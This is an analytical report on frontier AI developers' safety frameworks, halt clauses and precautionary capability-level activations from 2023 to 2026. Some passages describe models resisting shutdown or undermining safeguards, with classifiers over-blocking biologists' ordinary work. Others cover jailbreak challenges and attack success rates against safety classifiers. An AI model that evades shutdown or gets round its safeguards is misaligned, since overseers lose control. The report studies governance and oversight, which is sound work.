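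Four days after that announcement, Google signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sounded much firmer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed it too, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the sixteen signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quoted Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcoming the companies' commitments to halt their models.

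Meta's framework, from February 2025, had similar wording. If a model reached the critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated", Meta wrote, "we will stop development". TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* left out the condition, describing critical as the category "where the development of the model must stop". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, said Meta would stop if it could not mitigate the risk and the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe. "Uniquely" makes this a strict test, since a model that only made an attack much easier might not meet it. The matching sentence in a later version of the framework no longer includes the words "stop development".

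The Seoul and Meta clauses call for a halt when a risk cannot be mitigated, which covers fewer cases than a halt whenever a risk has not been mitigated, even though they sound more final than Anthropic's. For example, a developer might have a dangerous model and no adequate safeguard, but expect to find one within a year. Under OpenAI's rule, it would have to halt now. Under Meta's, it could argue that it doesn't have to stop because the risk can be mitigated, only not yet. Meta's separate rule against releasing high-risk models would prevent release in the meantime, but the developer might continue development. The Seoul text closes most of this gap because companies also agreed to continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

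### What a halt would cover

One reader of Anthropic's clause noticed that the "and/or", taken literally, let the company keep its promise by delaying a release while it went on scaling internally. The defender replied that the commitments on scaling and deployment were separate and had their own triggers. The rest of the policy supports this, since delaying a release would not have been enough when the missing item was security. But the reader's worry applies once the security is in place, because training could then continue without the protections against misuse, as it could under the 2025 rules.

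Anthropic counted use by its own staff as deployment, so a halt on deployment would have covered that use too. At ASL-3, the company would monitor internal use for abuse and for attempts by the model to take unexpected actions in the real world, and keep records of it for at least 30 days.

OpenAI's framework would not clearly have stopped the company from using a high-risk model internally. It defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as activities to enhance it. On a plain reading, engineers who used a finished high-risk model to write the company's software would be doing neither. The framework also required tighter security from the high level up, which might have meant restricting access to a short list of people, but that was one of several options. Much of the danger from a model that could speed up AI research would come from internal use.

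OpenAI also exempted "safety-enhancing development" from the halt on critical models. It makes little sense to forbid the work that would make a model safe, but much work improves both safety and ability. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its users did not want and more useful for what they do want. OpenAI gave no rule for telling safety work apart from capability work.

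At the critical level, Meta restricted activity inside the company more than the other developers did. The Tom's Guide article *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* reported that Meta would stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and add security to prevent theft. Google DeepMind's hold covered "deployment or development", and its stronger protections for released models included some monitoring of large-scale internal use.

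None of the three companies with detailed policies planned to stop selling its existing models during a pause. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said its partners would keep access to the models they already had. If a model already on sale proved more dangerous than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers. In an emergency, it would work quickly to add the minimum safeguards needed for "responsible continued service" to existing customers. It expected complete withdrawals to be rare because the tests were supposed to trigger early.

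### Who could end a halt, and the ways around it

All the companies kept the decision to resume for themselves. Anthropic's procedure gave no outside body a role in that decision at ASL-3, although its staff were to develop the biological tests with outside experts. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decided by default, the board could reverse the decision, and the Safety Advisory Group could not "filibuster". Google DeepMind did not say who would decide, and was still exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model set off a warning.

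OpenAI told its advisers to recommend safeguards "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and to treat pausing as a last resort, though a "potentially necessary" one. The company gave a similar reason for scoring the four fields separately, saying that safeguards tailored to one field would reduce the need for broader and more disruptive action.

OpenAI also wrote two practice scenarios. In the second, staff discover a much better way of prompting models and now expect the next model to reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, which triggers the rule against training the model further until safeguards bring the risk down to high. Colleagues then put together safeguards, the chief executive approves them, the board does not object, and tests show that they are sufficient. An outside auditor confirms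 this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and development goes ahead. The first scenario, about a model with high persuasive ability, also ends with OpenAI clearing the model for release. The safeguards don't fail in either scenario. Two short illustrations can't cover everything, but a company that took stopping seriously as a last resort would have had good reason to include a case where safeguards fail.

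The Seoul signatories likewise decided for themselves whether the remaining risk was tolerable. They were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". In October 2024 Anthropic restated its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". METR (2025) surveyed the published frameworks and noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level.

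Anthropic was the only one of the companies to publish an emergency exception in its first framework. It could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and if AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would have to consult governments first, though it would not need their permission, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. This exception is narrower than the escape clause METR had offered because it requires that consultation and because an ordinary competitor with looser standards would not trigger it.

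Under a stricter rule in a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger as if no other advanced AI systems existed. A model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if better vaccines or cyber defences made one of its abilities less dangerous. But it could not drop because another company had released an equally dangerous model, since Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

The easier way around any of these rules was to change them. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the company published the new text before acting on it. At OpenAI, any team could propose a change, and the leadership would decide, subject to the board. Google DeepMind expected its framework to "evolve substantially". Under the Seoul text, companies could also change their approaches if they publicly explained why. Flexibility made sense in 2023 and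 2024, when nobody knew which tests would work, but it also meant that a halt clause bound a company only as long as its leaders wanted to keep it.

### The levels left undefined

Anthropic's first policy had the clearest gap, because Anthropic could start on ASL-3 without having decided what protections ASL-4 would need. Nobody had built an ASL-4 model, and Anthropic described its method as "building the airplane while flying it". It committed to defining the ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests for detecting them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The summary table at the front of the policy included no further commitment about ASL-4.

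Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or might be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic thought such a model might require security that would make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even one helped by many Anthropic employees and the model itself. It might also require enough progress in interpretability and related research to make an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards. Outside auditors would check the work. Anthropic warned that the final version would probably look very different.

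Under Anthropic's procedure, a model that came close to the still-undefined ASL-4 would have triggered a pause that could not end until the company had defined the level and put the security measures in place. The missing definition was therefore a barrier to continuing, but Anthropic could remove it by writing a definition, and the policy set no minimum for what that definition had to contain.

OpenAI defined the critical level that would trigger a halt from the start in all four fields, though it called the definitions speculative. One critical ability was doing AI research without any human help, which OpenAI thought could lead to a runaway cycle of self-improvement. But it didn't specify which safeguards would end the halt, only that they had to be "sufficient" to bring the score down to high.

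Google DeepMind, by contrast, described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models in some detail, but left matching them to its capability thresholds for later. It also left higher thresholds for future versions of its framework. At the top level of protection, the company would have high confidence that nobody could access the dangerous ability, but it admitted that the technical options for achieving this were "currently an open research problem".

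### Whether any level meant stop

| Text | Is there a halt? | What triggers it | What it covers | Who lifts it | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes | A model nears the next level before the measures for that level are ready | Training, if security is missing; internal and external use, if misuse protections are missing | Anthropic | Emergency loosening; amendment by the board |
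| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | With safeguards, a model still scores critical (for development) or high or above (for release); a forecast also counts | Work that adds capability; external release | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Amendment by the leadership, subject to the board |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Yes, as one of two options | A model sets off a warning before protections are ready | Further development or deployment | Not stated | "Additional protocols", such as a finer test; later revision |
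| UK and Republic of Korea governments, May 2024 | Yes, "in the extreme" | Safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's thresholds | Developing or deploying the model at all | Each company | Changes of approach, with public reasons |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes | Critical risk that "cannot be mitigated" | Development; access shrinks to a few experts | Meta | None in the halt clause itself |

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in their early frameworks to halt training under conditions they had written down, and the Seoul commitments also had a pause clause. Google DeepMind came closer to having no such clause, because it could choose a finer test instead. People who say that the early frameworks had no level meaning "stop" may not mean that they had no pause clause, which would be wrong about Anthropic, OpenAI and the Seoul commitments.

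If they mean that no level required a company to stop regardless of its safeguards, they are right about all five texts. Every halt ends, or never begins, once the company judges its safeguards adequate, with no need for a regulator's approval, a treaty or a vote. In this report's terms, the early frameworks contained conditional pauses and upgrade points but no stopping points. Anthropic wrote openly that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe, partly because the same models might help to prevent catastrophes.

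The Seoul commitment comes closest to an exception, because a company that found no safeguard would have to give up the model for good. But the company itself would decide whether any safeguard could work, and a company under competitive pressure has a strong reason to keep looking. It could also return to the model if someone later invented a safeguard.

The remaining route to a stop is Hubinger's, which relies on requirements that nobody can yet meet. Anthropic admitted that higher levels might need "research or technical breakthroughs" to provide evidence of safety that was generally impossible to obtain in 2023. But such a requirement can hold a company back only if it is part of the rules. Anthropic's affirmative case was part of a guess about ASL-4, and Google DeepMind had not assigned its unsolved level of protection to any threshold. Only OpenAI had made such a requirement binding.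 It demanded dependable evidence that a critical model would not start dangerous tasks unprompted, but its leadership would decide what counted as dependable.

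## When a system of levels produces a pause, and how to tell preparation from leniency

A conditional pause happens only when a model reaches a capability threshold before its developer has the required safeguards. Its length depends on two dates. Let C be the date on which the model crosses the threshold, and S the date on which someone judges the safeguards adequate. The pause lasts

max(0, S − C)

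The pause lasts from C to S if the safeguards come later, and there is no pause if they come first. Karnofsky describes the same idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), where the developer delays only "if needed" to have its safeguards ready in time.

Suppose a company called Alder needs 12 months to build the safeguards its policy requires, and expects a model to cross the threshold in 9. It faces a 3-month pause. Then a new training method works better than expected, and the capability arrives in 4 months, so the pause grows to 8. Alder's executives don't want to wait that long, so they relax the standard to something their engineers can build in 5 months.

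| Alder's situation | C (month) | S (month) | Pause (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Capability arrives early | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Executives relax the standard | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The relaxed standard saves Alder seven months, although the model is as dangerous as before. This is possible because S is the date when the safeguards are judged adequate, and that judgement may be wrong. If nobody knows how to build the required safeguards, S can't be set and the result is METR's indefinite pause. The formula doesn't apply to a stopping point, because the developer's own safeguards cannot end that halt.

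### What moves the two dates

Nobody can observe C directly. In the Carnegie Endowment example, a model crosses the threshold when it gives a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The ideal experiment would compare how often such people succeed with and without the model, but nobody could responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute harmless materials, but these studies are still slow and expensive. Most tests at the time were therefore quick and easier than the real task, such as sets of biology questions. A model that does badly on them probably can't do the real task, but doing well doesn't show that it can.

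A developer may therefore be unable for a long time to show that risk is either low or high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, called this period the "grey zone". A developer that uses precautionary activation puts C at the start of the grey zone, and one that waits for proof puts it at the end. Suppose Alder's grey zone runs from month 4 to month 13 and its safeguards still take 12 months. With precautionary activation, Alder pauses for 8 months. If it waits for proof, it doesn't pause, but it spends 8 months using a possibly dangerous model without the full safeguards.

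Early warning mainly affects S, because a developer that sees a threshold coming can start work sooner. If Alder had started three months earlier, there would have been no pause under its original forecast. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU AI Act, asks developers to put such forecasts in writing. Signatories estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and give their assumptions. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts even earlier, with tests that take few resources and "pre-hazard" thresholds.

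Warnings help less if abilities improve in jumps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised a developer for tying some of its tests to noticeable gains in performance. By the time anyone notices a jump, the developer may not have enough time to prepare safeguards. The assessment recommended testing at frequent, regular intervals instead.

A safety margin makes the developer act before C. Anthropic, for example, planned to trigger its tests at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. It also counted a model as ASL-3 if further training costing less than 1% of the original training could give it the dangerous ability. If Alder has to halt two months before its expected crossing in month 9, it stops in month 7 and waits five months instead of three. The margin protects against late detection but lengthens the pause, unless Alder also starts its safeguards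 earlier. METR worried about tests that constantly give false alarms, and a developer that has already halted for several harmless models will find it easier to argue for a smaller margin.

Margins can also account for weaknesses in safeguards. *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that developers must quantify a margin for gaps in their tests and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. They then weigh the result against criteria they set beforehand. A larger margin of this kind makes S later, because the safeguards have to be better.

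Faster research can lengthen or shorten a pause. Better training methods bring C forward, as they did for Alder, and better security engineering brings S forward. But some safeguards take years even with plenty of money. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could not plausibly protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar to a pause.

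The developer can also revise the standard, as Alder did, or keep its wording and interpret it more loosely. Staff at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. According to Karnofsky, some thought that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. He believed the company probably met this easier version even without one of the main measures it had worked on, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic could therefore have faced a long pause or none, depending on which reading it chose.

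Revising a standard isn't necessarily lenient. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's focus on the weights had led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. A company that discovers this should change its priorities, even if the new standard takes less time to meet.

### The cost of waiting

Because waiting hurts a developer, the developer has a reason to start work on its safeguards early, which is the urgency Christiano hoped these policies would create. It has the same reason to be lenient in judging whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

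Karnofsky saw both effects at Anthropic. He believed the company's models would have been less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) without something like its scaling policy. Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because of the policy. The policy also helped coordinate people with different managers and priorities, who had to run the filters cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure partners selling the models used the filters too.

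At the higher levels, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. He had a reason to emphasise this pressure, because he was arguing for removing the commitment that caused it, but it was also awkward to admit about his own employer. GovAI reported the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy, and largely agreed with those reasons.

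Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much work remains. Alder might close a three-month gap by hiring more engineers. It couldn't close a gap of several years that way, but it could still relax the standard or decide that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. The temptation to be lenient should therefore be strongest at the highest levels, where the safeguards are hardest to build and a mistake would do the most harm. This fits Karnofsky's experience that the work towards ASL-3 had urgency and focus, while for ASL-4 Anthropic seemed to be choosing between long shots and gradual security improvements that might not be enough.

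He concluded that a safety goal motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable, which is sensible advice for managing staff. But if a developer chooses its required safeguards because it can finish them in time, S will nearly always come before C, and the level will rarely cause a pause. Someone still has to ask whether those safeguards are enough for the danger.

### Why few pauses prove neither side right

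Suppose Alder had kept its original standard, started work eight months earlier and finished in month 4, just as its model crossed the threshold. A competitor, Birch, has a model that crosses in the same month, but Birch started late and cut its standard to what it could build by then. For both companies, C and S are 4 and the pause is zero. Both announce that they have applied the required safeguards and are carrying on. Readers can't tell from the announcements which company prepared early, as defenders of safety levels want, and which lowered its standard, as critics expect.

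Both sides would therefore predict few pauses. Defenders expect developers to prepare in time. Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling policies, and according to the GovAI commentary, Anthropic was unlikely to pause even while it was promising to. Critics such as Habryka expected few pauses because they thought companies would find the standards easy to satisfy.

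A lack of long pauses does little to distinguish good preparation from lenient judgment. As an example with invented numbers, a reader might start out considering the two explanations equally likely, and think the chance of seeing no long pause is 90% if developers prepare well and 95% if they judge leniently. After seeing no long pause, the reader should put the probability of leniency at 95/(90 + 95), or about 51%, up from 50%. There may also have been no pauses because the models haven't reached the thresholds yet, or because the tests missed it when they did.

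A long pause is more informative. A developer that halts for eight months because its safeguards aren't ready has chosen to wait rather than relax its standard enough to continue. But it has also failed to prepare in time. A critic who demands pauses as proof of good faith is therefore asking for evidence that the best-prepared company could never provide.

### Four tests

More can be learned from what a developer did before and during the crossing.

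*Did the developer write the standard before the model crossed the threshold?* A company that writes its standard afterwards can describe the safeguards it already has. The standard also has to be specific enough for a reader to imagine the company failing it, and "adequate protection" is too vague for that. The European Commission code requires only a high-level description of the safeguards for each risk tier. It also lets a developer confirm its framework as late as two weeks before putting a model on the market, by which time the developer knows what it has built.

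*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, proposes that where nobody wrote a standard in time, developers should be held to the one people would have written a few years earlier. Its example is a hypothetical 2020 rule to pause development once AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. According to the post, this has now happened or nearly happened. The proposal is a useful check on how far expectations have moved, but nobody agreed to the 2020 rule, and it is easy to invent one in hindsight that today's models would break.

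*Did the developer leave the standard unchanged as the crossing neared?* Dated versions of the policy help answer this. Signatories of the EU code must record how and why they changed their frameworks, and Anthropic keeps a changelog dating back to September 2023. METR asked from the start that companies not change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. A late change counts against a developer if it makes the standard easier to meet and the main reason is that the company couldn't meet the old one, but it counts much less if new evidence showed that the old standard was protecting the wrong thing. A useful test is whether the company would have made the same change with the threshold still two years away. Readers also have to check whether the company reinterpreted the standard without changing the text, as the disagreement over ASL-3 security shows.

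*Did anyone independent judge whether the safeguards were adequate?* Karnofsky suggested in the Carnegie Endowment piece that an outside red team might certify protections only if it had tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model. He thought if-then commitments would probably need qualified external auditors and regulation to succeed in the long run. A company only partly passes this test if it hires outsiders to look for weaknesses but decides for itself which ones matter. The EU code asks developers to describe whether and how governments and other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, so a developer could comply by saying that they don't.

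Independent reviewers are also hard to find. Karnofsky wanted reviewers to have no connections that might create a conflict of interest. Owning no shares in Anthropic isn't enough, because many of its employees are friendly with people in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. He thought government agencies probably wouldn't want to comment publicly on a particular company's practices.

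*Did the developer bear a delay it would otherwise have avoided?* Companies postpone releases for many reasons, including bugs, shortages of computing power and a competitor's launch. In a convincing case, the company would record a dated finding that its safeguards weren't ready, stop work because of it, and restart once it had met the same standard. This is strong evidence because it is hard to fake. GovAI thought that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

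Failing this last test proves little, because a company that prepared perfectly would have no delay. It would have borne the costs earlier, by hiring engineers and holding back products so that those engineers could work on safety. If Alder published its 12-month standard a year before the crossing, never weakened it, and had outsiders confirm that the safeguards met it, its lack of a pause would be good evidence of preparation. Birch's changelog would show that it weakened its standard shortly before the crossing, and no outsider would have agreed that the new standard was enough.

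## How developers moved up to the middle levels, 2025 to 2026

Real companies have behaved like Alder in some respects and like Birch in others. Anthropic moved a model up to ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI moved one up to High in biology two months later. Neither company had established that its model was dangerous enough to need the higher level. Each applied the higher level's safeguards anyway when it released its model.

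### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic decided to use the ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether its next model would need them. It had released an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under ASL-2 because it judged the model far enough below the threshold for help with weapons. But that model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before they might be required, and wanted to start finding their faults early.

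The next model, Claude Opus 4, had mixed test results. In the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, Anthropic described a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

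| Group | Average score | Score relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had worked out that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so on this trial alone Anthropic could have argued for ASL-2. It decided the result was too close to rule out ASL-3, which was sensible with such small groups. At the extremes of both scores' margins of error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds. All the participants made critical errors, with or without Claude.

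Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the upper mark, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that mark in this trial. Readers couldn't tell whether scores had that limit, because Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores or the rubric.

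Other tests gave mixed results. In two long virology exercises, a score below 50% would have ruled out ASL-3, and a score above 80% would have been evidence that the model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while Anthropic's threshold was 27 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 18. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before. Deloitte's experts thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made mistakes that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

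Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3. Its Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, Hubinger's stress-testing team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. Epoch AI thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it considered activating ASL-3 "largely justified" because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility either.

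Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside it. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the virology exercises, above the mark for ruling out ASL-3 on both. Under Anthropic's scheme, those scores called for further evaluation. Anthropic still kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, because it gave people less help in the planning trial and Deloitte's experts found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial had used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the final one. The decision may well have been right, but the test marks left Anthropic a lot of room for judgement, even within one release.

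### What the ASL-3 safeguards achieved

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block dangerous answers. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower monitors looked for attacks that got through. Anthropic also offered rewards of up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field.

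The best evidence that such classifiers are hard to beat came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. But Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the challenge used earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to get past.

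Anthropic tested the version of its classifiers intended for release mostly with automated attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that disguised 25 harmful biology questions using known jailbreaking techniques. They also stopped 98.3% of attacks collected from outside testers, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had held up through thousands of hours of human attack. These are good results against known techniques, but they don't measure how the classifiers would do against someone who invents a new one.

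When someone finds a new attack method, Anthropic can generate many variations of it and train the classifiers on them. In one experiment, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, which matters to biologists who want to use the model for ordinary work.

Jailbreaks may also make a model less useful. In the public challenge, the answers people extracted were less detailed than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions and slightly more detailed on the other. Anthropic noted that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because people moved on once they had a passing answer instead of trying for the best one.

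Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available at most one day in every 5 to 10, or up to 73 days a year. The company thought the risk was still low because an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and because it would be fixing jailbreaks as they appeared. But it wasn't sure that amateurs needed such prolonged help, and someone who could get a good plan in an afternoon would need a working jailbreak for only one day.

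Whether this was good enough depended on how Anthropic read its own policy, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It admitted that stricter readings were possible, including one that also covered unlikely paths, but thought they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits. Anthropic had reasons for its reading, since the policy provided for fixing jailbreaks after release and so could hardly have required perfect defences. Still, it chose that reading in the same report that concluded it had met the standard.

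Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed the weights had to get a second person's approval each time. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. Security work occupied 5.2% of its staff, just within the planned 5 to 10%. The standard did not cover employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request it. Anthropic had amended the standard in the same month as the release.

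### OpenAI's High designations

On 18 June 2025, before it moved up, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and that it would not release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach that level. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it rated below High, and had used the experience to fix problems in its human review.

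Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, and treated it as High, calling this a precaution. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

Most of the test results had hardly changed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments from text and images. All of the models, including the much older GPT-4o, had beaten the average human score on that test. The agent did better than its predecessors on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, but still worse than the median expert.

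The agent improved most clearly on tasks that involved searching scattered sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions of this kind, and it answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers also found it more accurate than o3 at identifying how to cause the most harm with the least effort. Seven other experts were impressed by its knowledge, but reported errors that could make someone with some experience lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

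OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Under any system of graduated levels, a company that compares each model only with the previous one can cross a threshold through several small improvements without ever reporting a large change. It can avoid this by treating one of the small steps as the crossing, though OpenAI could have applied the same reasoning to an earlier model or waited for a later one.

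OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions for risky biology. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked them for dangerous content. OpenAI also banned users who tried to make weapons and could report them to the police.

Without the other layers of safeguards, the trained model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts written by biology PhDs who were trying to get dangerous answers, compared with 77.9% for an earlier model, o4-mini. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a separate set of difficult examples, and about a third of its alarms on that set were false. OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples, including attacks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so the safeguards should do better in ordinary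 use. An attacker would also have to beat several layers at once. But a month earlier, in remarks that Dataconomy quoted in *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025), Heidecke had said that even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would not be enough, because "We basically need, like, near perfection." Tests on such difficult examples can't show whether OpenAI had met that standard.

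The company's Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the model as High and then found the safeguards sufficient, using an internal report that OpenAI published in summary. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, criticized OpenAI for not stating whether it had put in place the security controls that High requires. The reviewer added that the security standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

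OpenAI has kept later models at the same level. Its *GPT-5* system card uses nearly the same wording about a lack of definitive evidence for the reasoning version of GPT-5, and OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High. It then launched GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High too. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card, that model scored 63.2% on a test based on real laboratory procedures, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has kept making its models more useful in the laboratory with the safeguards in place, so the threshold has worked as an upgrade point. This may be good for medicine, as METR had hoped when it proposed the approach, but it is also what critics predicted.

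Cybersecurity later followed the same course. ChatGPT agent was below High in cybersecurity. In a simulated network belonging to a small online shop, it failed to complete the attack alone or with hints, but succeeded when testers supplied part of the code. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again described the designation as precautionary in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

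### How hard each developer looks

A model moves up a level only if its developer tests for the relevant ability. Epoch AI counted ten kinds of biological risk test for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro were even less comprehensive, and about 80% of them were automatically marked question sets. A narrow set of tests can miss a model's approach to a threshold, which is a problem for a framework that relies on test warnings to trigger the company's response. Epoch AI found no published biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

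Trials with human participants are rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one, though Epoch AI mentions that Meta ran one for its older Llama 3 model.

Two similar models can therefore end up at different levels because different companies tested them. OpenAI rated o4-mini below High. Epoch AI considered it broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders did not know how it would do in Anthropic's planning trial. Someone seeking help with a weapon could try whichever model had the weaker safeguards, so a company's careful decision to move its own model up protects the public less than it would if every developer ran the same tests.

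### Safeguards before proof, and release on the same day

The case for precautionary activation is strongest when proof takes a long time to get. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. If the company had waited for proof, it might have sold Opus 4 for months with only ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that acting early let the company practise with the safeguards "before we needed them". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and recommended that other developers do the same.

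When a company decides as a precaution to apply the safeguards whatever the tests show, its testers also have less reason to hope for a reassuring result.

But precaution also made it easy to release both models. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model while announcing that they could not tell whether it might help a novice make a biological weapon. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. That is true, but not releasing it was also an option. Under the approach to nuclear power that Campos described, an operator who can't show that a plant is safe doesn't get to run it. Precautionary activation puts the burden of proof on the developer only when it chooses the level. After that, the developer only has to satisfy itself that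 the safeguards meet that level's standard.

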